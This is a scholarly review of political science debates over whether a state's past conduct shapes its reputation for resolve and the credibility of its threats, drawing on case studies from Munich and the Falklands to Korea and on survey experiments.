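Her finding does not show that past conduct is irrelevant. A regional measure treats every dispute in the region alike, but a challenger usually needs to know how much the defender cares about a particular island or border, and must learn that from another source.

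### Where estimates of interests come from

A challenger can count another government's tanks, but it cannot directly observe how much that government values an island or how many casualties it would accept. The government has a strong incentive to exaggerate both, so its behaviour in an earlier dispute is one of the few clues available. In formal models of bargaining, a state that backs down reveals that it valued the prize (V) less than it feared the costs of fighting (C), and later challengers revise their estimates of V and C. Reputation then affects credibility through challengers' estimates of power and interests, and researchers who treat it as a rival explanation, in experiments or archival work, will misclassify some of its effect.

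Harvey and Mitton make this objection and support it with three confrontations between the United States and weaker opponents:

| Opponent | What he had seen | What he expected or did |
|---|---|---|
| Ratko Mladić, Bosnian Serb commander, 1995 | The UN and NATO had backed down or stopped bombing early | Rejected one of NATO's three demands even after heavy air strikes began |
| Slobodan Milošević, Yugoslav president, 1998–99 | Limited bombing in Bosnia and elsewhere, and American reluctance to take casualties | Told an American envoy that the bombing would be "very polite" |
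| Saddam Hussein, Iraqi president, 2003 | Air strikes without an invasion in 1998; a ground war that stopped short of Baghdad in 1991 | Air strikes only, or an invasion that would again stop short of Baghdad |

The evidence about Mladić is the weakest. He refused to move his heavy weapons away from Sarajevo, and NATO, which had paused its bombing, resumed it on 5 September. He gave in nine days later. Harvey and Mitton infer that he had doubted that NATO would persist until it started bombing again. But the bombing was also destroying his equipment, and Croatian and Bosnian government troops were taking territory from his side, so a change in the balance of power could explain his decision just as well.

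Milošević's remark is better evidence of what he expected, although he did not say why he expected it. He later told the German foreign minister that he could stand many deaths and the West could not. This is a belief about a lasting trait, and Harvey and Mitton trace the belief to American conduct from Vietnam to Somalia. NATO then bombed for 78 days, using a strategy designed to keep its own losses low, and Milošević gave in.

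The Iraqi case fits the objection best because each of Saddam's expectations matches a particular precedent. A large American and British ground force had assembled on his border by March 2003, so if he had judged by current power, he should have thought a full invasion likelier than he did.

These opponents had little doubt about American power. They were mainly uncertain how much of it the United States would use over a place of limited importance to it, which past behaviour can help to show. Press studied confrontations between great powers in which the military balance was changing or in dispute, and the value of the places at stake was often obvious. Both sets of findings could be correct for the crises they cover. Harvey and Mitton also object that past actions theory was too easy a target, since no prominent deterrence theorist thought reputation was the only thing that mattered. The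 objection is fair, but it does not explain why Press found so little sign that reputation had even a modest influence.

Press anticipated the objection about interests. He answered that if leaders used an adversary's history to estimate its interests or power, this would count as evidence for reputation, and the documents would contain remarks like the one about the missed deadline. According to *Selling Schelling Short*, he concluded that leaders in his cases rarely or never referred to an adversary's past behaviour when assessing its threats.

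The answer is convincing where officials explained how they had reached their estimates, but less so where they only stated them. For example, a researcher would have to classify "Khrushchev does not care enough about Berlin to fight" as a judgement about current interests, even if the speaker had reached it by watching him abandon a deadline.

### What leaders already know when a crisis starts

Fearon's argument implies that such remarks will be common. A challenger considers the defender's record when deciding whether to start a crisis. Once the crisis begins, both sides have already taken that record into account, so officials focus on new developments, such as a mobilisation or an ultimatum.

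The earlier example shows how this could mislead a historian. The retreat tempted the challenger whose gains and losses were equal to make a challenge, and the defender's mobilisation was then enough to deter it. Minutes from that week would refer often to the mobilisation and might not mention the retreat, even though the crisis would not have happened without the retreat.

In War on the Rocks, the political scientists Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo apply this argument to Press's cases. They argue that sceptics saw leaders such as Hitler discussing an opponent's capabilities and resolve more than its past behaviour, and wrongly concluded that past behaviour was unimportant. They recommend looking at general deterrence, which operates before a crisis begins. They have also found in dispute records that states that had backed down faced more challenges.

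In the *Atlantic* article, Press says his claim about credibility applies "at least during crises". Fearon's argument is compatible with that claim, but is a serious problem for the further conclusion that a state can retreat without suffering for it later.

### Argentina's reading of Britain

Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands on 2 April 1982 illustrates both objections. Argentina had claimed the islands for generations and spent years negotiating over them, but Britain would not transfer them against the wishes of the roughly 1,800 inhabitants. Argentina's military junta decided to take them, confident that Britain would not respond with force.

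The foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, based this confidence partly on British conduct elsewhere. He thought Britain had preferred to make deals ever since the Suez crisis of 1956, when it attacked Egypt and then withdrew. His most recent example was Rhodesia, where he believed Britain had abandoned 600,000 of its subjects. He inferred that Britain would not fight for a distant colony with far fewer people.

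The Argentines discussed these precedents before the invasion. Afterwards, as a British naval force sailed south, their representatives kept saying that Britain did not value the islands enough to fight for them. A historian who read only the records from those weeks would find a judgement about British interests and no mention of Suez or Rhodesia. Under Press's method, this would look like support for current calculus theory, even though Britain's past conduct had helped to produce the judgement.

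The junta also had current evidence. The islands are about 8,000 miles from Britain, and fewer than a hundred marines were defending them. In 1981 the British government announced that it would withdraw HMS *Endurance*, its only naval patrol ship in the area, and Parliament passed a nationality law that denied many islanders full citizenship. Even without knowing about Suez, an observer could have concluded from this that Britain cared little about the Falklands and would struggle to retake them. The case shows that leaders can use an opponent's record to estimate its interests, but it cannot show that Argentina would not have invaded if Britain had behaved differently in Rhodesia.

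The precedents could also be read in other ways. Britain had used force at Suez and stopped largely because of American financial pressure. In the 1960s it had fought Indonesia in Borneo to protect Malaysia. Closer to the Falklands, Argentina had set up a base on the British island of Southern Thule in 1976, and Britain had protested but did not remove it. If the junta had given Borneo as much weight as Rhodesia, it might have expected the war that followed, in which British forces retook the islands in June.

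## The case that observers judge by character or circumstance

What observers learn from a state's record depends partly on the observers. The Argentine junta, for example, remembered Rhodesia from Britain's record and overlooked Borneo. Jonathan Mercer, in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), argues that people explain another state's conduct differently depending on whether they welcomed it. He concludes that a reputation for resolve is not worth fighting for.

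### Mercer's argument

In Mercer's account, a reputation forms only when an observer explains an act by the actor's character and then uses that explanation to predict what the actor will do in a different situation. If German ministers think Russia yielded because its army was in ruins, they attribute the act to circumstance and have no reason to expect Russia to yield again once the army recovers.

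Mercer's "desires" hypothesis is about the first step. He argues that people explain unwelcome acts by character and welcome acts by circumstance. An adversary's firmness is unwelcome, while its retreat is a relief. With an ally it is the other way round:

| | Stands firm | Yields |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Unwelcome, explained by character: can gain a reputation for resolve | Welcome, explained by circumstance: gains no reputation for irresolution |
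| Ally | Welcome, explained by circumstance: gains no reputation for resolve | Unwelcome, explained by character: can gain a reputation for irresolution |

In the worked example, a challenger that initially put the probability of resistance at 0.65 raised it to 0.75 after a stand or lowered it to 0.47 after a retreat, a gap of 0.28. An adversary that followed Mercer's pattern would stay at 0.65 after a retreat, which would reduce the gap to 0.10. An ally would learn from the retreat but not from the stand, so its gap would be 0.18.

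Even if Mercer is right, standing firm never damages a defender's reputation for resolve and sometimes improves it. To conclude that reputation is not worth fighting for, he also has to show that this benefit is smaller than the losses from fighting.

Learning from only one kind of act would also produce large errors over time. Suppose a defender stands firm in five disputes and retreats in five. With the example's figures, an adversary that counted only the times it stood firm would be 98% sure that the defender was resolute, while one that counted all ten disputes would put the chance below 1%. If adversaries learned this way, old enemies would greatly overestimate each other's resolve. The Soviet officials Hopf studied behaved roughly as Mercer would expect, since they did not think the United States irresolute after Vietnam. Hitler did not fit Mercer's account when he called the Allied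 leaders little worms after Munich, and neither did Costa Méndez when he inferred from Rhodesia that Britain would not fight.

### The crises before the First World War

Mercer tested his theory against deterrence theory in three crises: Morocco in 1905–06, Bosnia-Herzegovina in 1908–09 and Agadir in 1911. In a passage that Appel reprints, Mercer says that leaders in the crises before the First World War did worry about their reputations, but were often mistaken.

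Deterrence theorists expect a state that retreats to look irresolute to everyone, and a state that stands firm to look resolute to everyone. Mercer agrees with them about allies that yield and adversaries that stand firm, so the cases that can distinguish the two theories are adversaries that yield and allies that stand firm.

The Moroccan crisis began when Kaiser Wilhelm II visited Tangier in March 1905 and challenged France's dominance in Morocco. According to Small Wars Journal, Germany later called up reserve units and France moved troops to the German border. In June the French cabinet gave in to German pressure and abandoned its foreign minister, Théophile Delcassé. The British prime minister, Arthur Balfour, told the king that Britain could not at present count on France as "an effective force in international politics", or trust it to withstand threats. Mercer would expect Britain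 to react this way to a friend that had yielded, but so would a deterrence theorist.

The Bosnian crisis is a case in which an adversary yielded. Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia in October 1908, and Russia dropped its opposition the following March after Germany demanded a plain answer. In July 1914 the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, thought Russia was not yet ready for war but would be in a few years. He was judging Russia by its circumstances, as Mercer would predict. However, Russia had recently lost a war to Japan and been through a revolution, so even an unbiased observer would have blamed weakness for its retreat in 1909. Jagow's emphasis on current strength also fits Press's theory.

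British views of Germany are harder for Mercer to explain. Germany gave way on most points at the Algeciras conference of 1906, where only Austria-Hungary gave it steady support. By Mercer's theory, British officials should have explained this welcome result by Germany's isolation. But in January 1907 Eyre Crowe, a senior Foreign Office official, compared Germany to a blackmailer, whose trade is "generally ruined by the first resolute stand" against him. He was describing a lasting trait that would lead Germany to yield again if Britain stood firm. Crowe was only one official, and he based his judgement on two decades of disputes, but Mercer says adversaries seldom draw such an inference.

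In July 1911 Germany sent a gunboat to the Moroccan port of Agadir. 1914-1918-Online's *Moroccan Crises 1905-1911* (2014) describes a climate of extreme paranoia in which each government believed another was deceiving it with the help of a third. German diplomats, for example, wrongly thought France and Spain were coordinating their operations in Morocco. This suspicion resembles Mercer's dispositional explanations, but it concerned governments' intentions, and a government can have hostile intentions without being willing to fight for them.

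During the same crisis, British officials worried that France would make a private bargain with Germany, even though France had held out at Algeciras. Mercer would predict this, since he thinks an ally gets no lasting credit for standing firm. But the officials also had good reason to worry, because the French prime minister, Joseph Caillaux, was negotiating with Germany behind his own foreign minister's back.

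Mercer later found a clearer example in the Korean War. His account, part of which appears in The American Conservative's *The Cult of "Credibility"*, says Acheson feared that Chinese leaders thought the United States too hesitant to make a real stand. But Mao believed that the Americans meant to destroy his revolution, perhaps with nuclear weapons. The United States was already fighting in Korea by then, so the example shows that an adversary can interpret a stand as a sign of character, but not what Mao would have concluded from a retreat.

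### The exchange of 1997

Dale Copeland and Paul Huth published replies to Mercer in *Security Studies* in 1997. Copeland questioned Mercer's assumption that states see their allies as outsiders. As NIDS explains the objection, Mercer expects a protected state to attribute its protector's help to circumstances, such as the protected state's economic value to the protector. But long-standing allies may see themselves as one team and only the enemy as an outsider. People tend to credit their own side's good behaviour to character, so an ally that stands firm could earn a reputation for resolve.

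If Copeland is right, the predictions for allies depend on how close the alliance is. Britain and France had settled their colonial disputes only a year before Delcassé fell, and they had no formal alliance. Balfour's reaction is therefore poor evidence of how NATO members would explain each other's conduct after decades of joint planning.

According to NIDS, Huth clarified the concepts and theory. Whether a country has a reputation can depend on how broadly a writer defines the term. Dafoe and colleagues, who include Huth, count beliefs about any behavioural tendency, not only about character. Suppose observers notice that a country backs down whenever its governing coalition is close to collapse. In Mercer's terms this explanation is situational, so the country has no reputation for irresolution. Under the broader definition it has a reputation for yielding in those conditions, and a challenger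 could wait for the next coalition crisis.

Huth's research on deterrence also conflicts with Mercer's prediction about adversaries that yield. Huth and his co-authors repeatedly found that states that had been conciliatory in one crisis did worse in later confrontations with the same opponent.

Mercer replied in the same issue with *Reputation and Rational Deterrence Theory*. He had argued in the book that his evidence was inconsistent with a rationalist account of reputation, in which observers update their beliefs as new evidence arrives. His narrow definition helps to distinguish his account from the rationalist one. If a state yields because it has no ships in the region, and observers expect it to yield again while it still has none, a broad definition could count this as reputation even though the lack of ships explains both the retreat and the expectation. But the narrow definition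 leaves out some of what governments want to know, because a challenger that correctly predicts a retreat benefits just as much whether it attributes the retreat to character or to circumstance.

### How the psychology has held up

Mercer relied on research into how people explain behaviour. One well-known finding is the correspondence bias, a tendency to infer lasting traits from behaviour that the situation fully explains (Gilbert and Malone, 1995, *The Correspondence Bias*). In a 1967 experiment, Edward Jones and Victor Harris had students read essays for or against Fidel Castro. Even when the students knew the writers had been told which side to take, they thought those who had defended Castro liked him more.

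Gilbert and Malone describe four reasons observers give too much weight to character and too little to circumstance. Observers may be unaware of the pressures on the actor, or may underestimate how strongly those pressures affect people. Their knowledge of the situation may make them see the behaviour as more extreme than it was. Or they may judge character first and then fail to correct fully for the situation. Governments have intelligence services and time to reconsider, which should reduce some of these errors, though leaders under pressure may still make them.

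This bias alone does not support Mercer's theory. It leads observers to explain both welcome and unwelcome acts by character, so they should see an adversary that retreats under overwhelming pressure as irresolute. Mercer also needs evidence that people's wishes affect their explanations.

A 2006 meta-analysis found little support for the related idea that people explain their own acts by circumstance and other people's by character, although textbooks had long described this actor-observer asymmetry as firmly established. The psychologist Bertram Malle combined 173 studies in the analysis. Malle and Knobe report that the average effect was close to zero, between −0.015 and 0.095 standard deviations depending on the statistical method.

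This result weakens Mercer's hypothesis less than it might seem to. When Malle separated good events from bad ones, he found that observers put more weight on character than the people involved did when the event was bad, as expected, but less when it was good. This pattern fits Mercer's hypothesis. However, most of these studies asked individuals to explain everyday events, and an event that was bad for the actor was not necessarily unwelcome to the observer. An enemy's defeat, for example, is bad for the enemy but welcome to the observer, so the studies are only indirect evidence about rival states.

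Malle and Knobe also question whether character and circumstance are the right categories for explaining deliberate acts. People usually explain such acts by the actor's reasons, meaning its beliefs and desires. In six studies, Malle, Knobe and a co-author found support for a theory based on this distinction and no evidence of the traditional asymmetry.

Their criticism poses a problem for anyone who classifies diplomats' statements. "Russia yielded because it thought Germany would attack" describes a belief, which could reflect either an accurate view of German forces or a timid government. A researcher would have to decide which before counting the statement for or against Mercer. "Russia yielded because it did not care enough about Serbia" describes a desire, and an observer could use it to predict what Russia would do in the next Serbian crisis without judging Russia's general character.

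### Enemies who look weak and enemies who look resolute

Mercer says that adversaries rarely get a reputation for lacking resolve. Shannon and Dennis (2007) challenge this in *Militant Islam and the Futile Fight for Reputation*, using militant Islamists' views of American and Soviet interventions in the Muslim world since the 1980s. They argue that observers with strong motives can explain away an enemy's firmness, so even a state that fights gains no reputation for resolve.

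In his 1996 declaration of war against the United States, for example, Osama bin Laden mocked the Americans for leaving Lebanon after a bombing killed 241 of their servicemen in 1983, and for leaving Somalia after losing 18 soldiers in Mogadishu in 1993. He gave much less attention to the American-led war that had driven Iraq out of Kuwait. Militants likewise remembered mainly the Soviet Union's defeat in Afghanistan, although it had fought there for nine years and lost about 15,000 soldiers.

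These statements were also propaganda. Bin Laden was trying to recruit fighters, so he had good reason to describe the enemy as weak whatever he believed. The American withdrawals were real, and an unbiased observer could have concluded from them that the United States was sensitive to casualties where it had little at stake. Evidence that militants ignored acts of firmness that required sacrifice therefore indicates bias more strongly than their comments on the withdrawals do.

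Shannon and Dennis agree with Mercer that fighting for reputation is futile, but their reasons conflict with his. Mercer thinks an adversary's retreat does little damage to its reputation. If the militants meant what they said, retreats did a lot of damage, and standing firm did little to repair it.

In the survey of China's neighbours, by contrast, people who disliked China tended to think it more resolute. Chubb and colleagues suggest that a state trying to look resolute may convince mainly the people who already dislike it, and so harden their opposition to compromise.

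This fits Mercer's prediction that people will see a firm adversary as resolute. But the survey did not ask respondents to explain a particular Chinese act, so it cannot show whether they attributed China's actions to character.

The survey respondents and the militants may have judged differently because they had different things to fear or gain. Someone who lives near China and fears it has little reason to assume it will back down. A militant leader who has already decided to fight needs his followers to believe they can win. If so, observers' hostility toward a state is not enough to predict how they will judge its resolve, and Mercer's theory would also have to account for what they plan to do.

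### Does anarchy prevent such reputations?

In 2005, Shiping Tang went further than Mercer and argued that the international system itself prevents reputations for resolve from forming. The system is anarchic, meaning that no authority above states can protect them or enforce their agreements. Tang argues that a government therefore has to prepare for a resolute enemy and an unreliable ally, even if the enemy has backed down before and the ally has helped before. He calls leaders' concern for their reputations a "cult" because they keep making sacrifices for something they cannot obtain.

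Mercer (2013), in *Emotion and Strategy in the Korean War*, argues that people worry needlessly about their reputations because they treat their feelings as evidence and interpret new information to fit them. A leader who feels humiliated by a retreat may take the feeling as proof that foreign governments have lost respect for the country.

The main problem with Tang's argument is that preparing for the worst is different from expecting it. A government may keep enough forces to resist a determined neighbour while believing that the neighbour will probably back down. Governments also have to decide which disputes to start and how much to demand, and if they treated every adversary as fully resolute, few would ever issue a challenge hoping the other side would easily back down, as Germany did over Venezuela and Argentina did over the Falklands. Researchers have also found that states acquire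 reputations for honesty, for repaying debts and for keeping alliance commitments in the same anarchic system. Tang would have to explain why anarchy prevents observers from learning about resolve but not about these traits.

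## The case that honesty matters more than toughness

Anne Sartori argues in *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005) that a government that wants others to believe its threats can do better by openly giving way on small issues than by fighting over them, as long as it threatens only when it means to fight. A state caught bluffing is less likely to be believed for a time, and the prospect of this keeps most diplomacy honest. Over many disputes, honest states in effect trade issues, each getting its way more often on what it values most and conceding more often on the rest.

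### How words that cost nothing can carry information

An irresolute state can issue the same threat as a resolute one, so a challenger would seem to have no reason to believe either. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk. One well-known explanation of why threats can still be credible is that leaders face audience costs. Voters punish a leader who threatens in public and then backs down, so leaders threaten only when they mean it. In an earlier article, *The Might of the Pen* (2002), Sartori showed that threats can be informative without this punishment, so her argument also covers dictators and private warnings.

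She models diplomacy as a long series of disputes, each with up to four moves:

1. The challenger decides whether to demand something the defender holds.
2. The defender replies, either threatening to fight or not.
3. The challenger presses its demand or drops it.
4. If the challenger presses, the defender fights or yields.

The states in the model differ mainly in how much each one cares about the issue at hand, which only that state knows. The challenger therefore learns from an honest threat how much the defender cares about this dispute, not what the defender's character is.

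An example with invented numbers shows why a defender might stay honest. Suppose half its disputes are over minor issues worth 2 to it and half are over major issues worth 10. It can keep what is at stake by fighting, but it loses 4 whenever it fights, so it would fight only over the major issues. Three-quarters of challengers drop their demands when they believe its threats, and none do when they don't.

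Bluffing over a minor issue brings in 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 on average. A quarter of the time, however, the challenger presses, the defender yields and everyone learns that it was bluffing. Suppose that challengers then ignore its words for the next six disputes, three of them major. The defender has to fight in those three, which leaves it with 6 each time. If challengers still believed it, a threat would have brought it 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9. Getting caught therefore costs it 3 × 3 = 9, and the expected loss from bluffing is

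0.25 × 9 = 2.25.

This is more than 1.5, so the defender does better to concede the minor issue. If challengers ignored the defender for only two disputes, its expected loss would be 0.75 and it would bluff.

Once challengers stop believing a state, they are right to keep ignoring what it says, because it loses nothing more by bluffing and may as well threaten every time. By the same logic, if states expected nobody ever to believe them, none would have a reason to be honest, and everyone would be right to disbelieve them. The model therefore shows that honest diplomacy can last, but not that states will arrive at it.

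It also does not require complete honesty. With these figures, bluffing is still the better choice over an issue worth between 3 and 4, which is almost worth fighting for. If such issues are rare, challengers can believe most threats.

Guisinger and Smith (2002) likewise argue in *Honest Threats* that credibility comes from the benefits a country or leader expects to keep gaining from an honest record. Others believe diplomatic statements only while that record is unmarred, so leaders keep their word in order to be believed in later crises. Their honesty therefore depends on how much those crises matter to them. If the defender above valued each dispute at 90% of the one before, its expected loss from bluffing would be about 1.58, enough to keep it honest. At 80%, the loss would be 1.11, and it would bluff. A leader who expects to leave office soon might be just as tempted to bluff, unless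 voters replace leaders to restore the country's record.

Cheap talk can also work without a reputation for honesty. Trager (2011), in *Multidimensional Diplomacy*, studies negotiations over more than one issue. A state that says which issue it would fight for may weaken its claim to the others, so it has a reason to answer truthfully.

### Yielding openly and yielding after a threat

Suppose one state openly gives up an island as not worth a war, while another threatens war over a similar island and then yields. Later, each threatens to fight for a port.

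An observer who judges by resolve doubts both threats, while one who judges by honesty doubts only the bluffer's. The two standards give these results for the possible combinations of words and conduct:

| What the state said | What it did | Reputation for resolve | Reputation for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would fight | Fought | Gains | Gains |
| It would fight | Yielded | Suffers | Suffers |
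| It would not fight | Yielded | Suffers | Gains |
| It would not fight | Fought | Gains | Suffers |

The United States came close to the last combination in 1950. In January, Acheson left South Korea outside the line he said American forces would hold in the Pacific, and in June those forces went to war to defend it. A foreign government could conclude both that the Americans were tougher than they had sounded and that their statements about where they would not fight were unreliable.

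For small places, Sartori's advice is nearly the opposite of Schelling's, but a government has to follow it early. By 1958 other governments already associated the United States with the defence of Quemoy, so they might have seen even a frank withdrawal as a broken commitment. Open concessions also carry a risk that is not apparent in the island example. When a state announces what it will not fight for, its rivals learn where they can safely make demands, and they may make more of them.

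### Finding the bluffs

Sartori tested the theory statistically on the escalation of international disputes. She also examined whether a defender's reputation for honesty affected other states' decisions to start militarised disputes and attempts at deterrence. According to Tingley and Walter (2011), she found that governments that invested in such reputations negotiated more effectively with foreign leaders.

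How far a result like this favours honesty over resolve depends on how the researcher identifies a bluff. Dispute records do not contain a government's intentions. The obvious sign of a bluff is that a state made a threat and then yielded when the other side pressed, but a resolve theorist would count the same event as a retreat. If states with such a record do worse later, the result fits both theories. The useful comparison is with states that yielded without threatening, but many of those never appear in the data, because a concession made before anyone threatens force leaves no militarised dispute to record.

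Backing down from a threat is also an unreliable sign of dishonesty. A government may mean a threat and abandon it when its army suffers a setback or its coalition collapses. And a bluff that works is never exposed. During the 2026 war with Iran, the USC Center on Public Diplomacy recounts, the US president warned that "a whole civilization will die tonight" and agreed to a two-week pause 90 minutes before his deadline. Iran had offered a ten-point proposal, and the White House called the warning "a very strong threat that led to results". The threat worked, but foreign governments could not tell from the outcome whether the president would have carried it out or was bluffing.

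The same ambiguity affects the Berlin crises, which otherwise look like strong evidence against Sartori. Khrushchev let his first deadline pass, yet Press found that American and British officials took Soviet threats more seriously afterwards. If Sartori is right, a state caught bluffing should be taken less seriously. But the Western powers had agreed to talks on Berlin before the deadline expired, so officials could have concluded that the threat had gained Khrushchev something, not that he had been caught bluffing.

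Sartori's main case is China's failure in 1950 to deter the United States in Korea. In early October Beijing warned through the Indian ambassador that it would enter the war if American troops crossed the 38th parallel, the line dividing the two Koreas. American officials dismissed the warning as a bluff, and Chinese troops entered Korea later that month. Sartori uses the case to show how bluffs can hurt a state's diplomacy. China had vowed that year to take Taiwan, but had put off the invasion after the US Navy moved into the strait. The Americans had other reasons for doubt, however. Washington distrusted the ambassador, and China was poor and had barely finished a civil war. Press could explain the mistake by that weakness, without mentioning Taiwan.

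Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of words. In Tingley and Walter's *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, participants played a game for money in which defenders tried to keep potential entrants out. Costless threats deterred opponents in the early periods of play. This fits Sartori's theory, because defenders have the most future credibility to protect early on. But defenders also became more eager to fight after making threats. If people simply dislike going back on their word, their threats would carry information even if nobody tracked their past behavior.

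A damaged record might also make a state tougher. Clare and Danilovic (2010), in *Multiple Audiences and Reputation Building in International Conflicts*, argue that a state that has failed in past disputes and faces several rivals has an incentive to build a reputation for resolve. Challengers who understood this would have some reason to believe a recent bluffer's next threat.

Sartori accepts that a state can also have a reputation for resolve. Her later working paper, *International Reputation with Changing Resolve* (2016), models two successive disputes in which part of the defender's resolve is hidden and may change in between. The defender can gain a reputation for resolve if enough of the hidden part usually carries over to the second dispute. Such a reputation becomes harder to form if nearly all of the hidden part carries over, because an irresolute defender then expects to need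 the reputation later and will not reveal its weakness in the first dispute unless the challenger offers more than it is willing to give.

For a similar reason, Sartori doubts that the United States could have gained a reputation for resolve in Korea to use in Europe, to the extent that American leaders already expected crises there. Such a reputation would have been so valuable that even an irresolute government had a motive to fight for it. This is a problem for Schelling's argument, which is most persuasive when a small dispute comes before a much larger one that everyone can foresee.

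### Threats also need assurances

Mao gave American promises little weight during the same period in which the Americans were discounting China's warnings. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) cites historical research which holds that the crossing of the parallel on 7 October convinced him that war with the United States was coming whatever he did. After that, more proof of American toughness could not deter him, because he saw no safety in holding back.

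Schelling argued that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the other person also believes that he won't be shot if he stops. He thought such assurances were hardest to make believable when one state demands that another give something up, and that a long record of keeping them might be the only proof.

Power makes the problem worse. Suppose a target would lose 3 by giving in to a demand and 10 from an attack. It thinks an attack is 80% likely if it refuses and 40% likely even if it complies. It expects to lose 8 by refusing and 3 + 4 = 7 by complying, so it complies. Now the state making the demand grows stronger. The target thinks an attack is 90% likely if it refuses, but also 70% likely if it complies, because a stronger state can more easily make further demands. It now expects to lose 9 by refusing and 3 + 7 = 10 by complying, so it refuses, even though it finds the threat more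 believable than before.

A record of violence could have the same effect. Cebul and colleagues cite Max Abrahms's argument that the acts that make terrorists' threats believable also make governments doubt that meeting the terrorists' demands would stop the violence. The 2003 invasion of Iraq fits this account too. Harvey and Mitton blame Saddam Hussein's defiance on his doubts about American resolve, but he also had little reason to comply if Washington meant to remove him anyway. His minister Tariq Aziz had complained that, under an earlier round of inspections, Iraq could do 70% of what the inspectors wanted and still have no guarantee against attack.

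Cebul and colleagues argue that a strong state can reduce such fears with a reputation for restraint, which it earns by making no further demands on those who comply. They tested this in March 2018 on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans, who read about an imaginary crisis in 2025. In the story, China demanded that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Senkaku/Diaoyu islands, promised peaceful relations and threatened "active measures" if Washington refused. Experts in the story said "active measures" meant provocations against nearby US forces.

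The researchers randomly varied which country was militarily superior in the region. They also varied whether China had kept to a 2020 deal with Vietnam to divide the Paracel Islands or had since pressed Vietnam for more. Participants then rated how likely China was to contest the American military presence if the United States refused the demand, and how likely even if it gave in. They also chose a response, from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs.

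| Change in the story | Belief in China's threat (5-point scale) | Belief in China's assurance (5-point scale) | Willingness to resist (4-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China militarily superior | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| China kept its deal with Vietnam | No clear effect | +0.34 | −0.29 |

A record of restraint made China's assurance more believable without weakening its threat, and made participants about 13% less willing to resist. Superior power weakened the assurance, as the theory predicts, but strengthened the threat by about twice as much, so participants became more willing to yield overall. The experiment therefore does not reproduce the pattern Cebul and colleagues set out to explain, in which overwhelming American strength leads targets to resist. They suggest the pattern might appear where the threat is already so credible that extra power adds little.

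The experiment offers only indirect evidence about toughness, since no version of the story gave China a record of fighting or standing firm. It also mixes restraint with honesty, because when China pressed Vietnam for more, it was breaking an agreement as well as being greedy. Cebul and colleagues themselves distinguish the two, noting that a state can bluff in disputes and still abide by every agreement it signs.

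Libya's experience had already given governments a reason to doubt American assurances. Before Muammar Gaddafi dismantled his nuclear programme in 2003, he repeatedly sought and received assurances that the United States would not press for regime change. Eight years later the United States joined the military intervention that helped overthrow him.

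## Do observers think less of a state that backed down? Experimental evidence

The theories described so far make different, testable predictions about two states that have the same power and the same interests in a dispute, when only one of them backed down last time. Schelling's argument implies that observers will expect less resolve from the state that backed down, while Press's implies that they will not. Mercer would expect mainly that state's allies to see it as less resolute.

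Historical cases rarely differ only in whether a state backed down. After Munich, for example, the Allies' record and their military position were both worse. An experimenter can invent cases that differ only in the record. Some participants, chosen at random, read that a country backed down in its last crisis, while others read that it stood firm. Everything else about the country is the same, so if the first group expects less resolve, the record is the reason.

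Experiments also avoid Fearon's selection problem. Records of crises mostly cover the challengers who came forward, but a researcher running a game can also count the players who chose not to challenge.

### Countries with random attributes

Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2019), in *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*, ran a conjoint experiment, a survey that randomly varies several attributes of the options it describes. Ordinary Americans read about a crisis between two unnamed countries and judged how resolved each country was. The attributes included military capabilities, what was at stake, conduct in past crises, type of government and what the countries had done to show that they were serious. A country could tie its hands, for example by making a public threat that would be embarrassing to abandon, or sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which it pays for whether or not it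 fights.

This design separates the effect of a country's record from everything else. Suppose, in a hypothetical result, that participants must say which of two countries will stand firm, and they pick 58% of the countries that stood firm in the past and 42% of those that backed down. Because a computer assigned the records at random, the two groups have the same average strength and stakes, so the 16-point difference is due to the record. Sorting the same answers by military strength gives the effect of power, also in percentage points.

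Participants in the experiment relied heavily on capabilities, stakes, signals and past actions, so Kertzer and colleagues call them "intuitive deterrence theorists". According to Chubb and colleagues, the effects did not vary with participants' education or foreign policy preferences. A 2021 corrigendum to *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* corrected the order of the labels on a graph and left the results in the text unchanged.

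The record made a difference even to participants who already knew the state's present power and interests. This counts against the strict form of current calculus theory, which holds that observers judge threats only by those two things. But people may use a record they are given without looking for one themselves. The participants read the record in a short description that gave them little else to consider, whereas Press's claim is about officials who have to bring up an opponent's history themselves during a crisis, and he found that they seldom do.

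The design may also understate how much a country's record matters. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) argue in *Revisiting Reputation*, as Harvey and Mitton do, that past actions can shape beliefs about a state's interests. A participant who reads that a country has high stakes has less need to infer them from its history.

Participants also saw democracies as less resolved than autocracies. Many scholars had expected the reverse, because they thought audience costs were higher in democracies. Chubb and colleagues cite a later experiment in the United States, Britain, Israel and South Korea that again found people more inclined to believe threats from autocracies.

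### When the country has a name

Mercer's theory depends on observers welcoming or resenting what a state does, but few people have feelings about a hypothetical Country A. Chubb and colleagues designed their survey of China's neighbours partly for this reason. China's record was not randomly assigned, so the survey was not an experiment, but it allows a rough check on whether people use a real country's past without being reminded of it.

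Respondents imagined a fatal collision between Chinese vessels and vessels from their own country. In India and Kazakhstan, the collision was between border patrols. In the scenario, China demanded to arrest the commander from the respondent's country and privately threatened economic punishment and, if necessary, force. On average, respondents put the chance that China would use force at 64.2%.

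Chubb and colleagues found that people in India, the Philippines and Vietnam were not clearly more likely to expect China to use force than people in the other eight places, after allowing for other influences. Their average estimates of the likelihood of force were 57.9% in India, 63.3% in the Philippines and 68.0% in Vietnam. China has fought wars with India and Vietnam and seized territory from the Philippines, so people there should have expected force more than the others did if a record of using force builds a reputation for resolve. China has also imposed economic punishments far more often than it has used force in recent decades, yet respondents thought the two about equally likely.

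Interests did seem to matter. People in Australia, New Zealand and Singapore, which claim no territory or resources in the disputed waters, put the chance of force 3.7 points higher than people in countries with rival claims. Press would expect this, because China has more at stake than those three countries.

The survey is weak evidence that records have no effect. It compares three countries with eight others that differ from them in many ways, and some of the fighting took place before most respondents were born. China's past use of force is also only a rough measure of whether it stood firm when challenged. Still, the survey and the conjoint experiment together suggest that the effect of a record depends a good deal on whether people are reminded of it.

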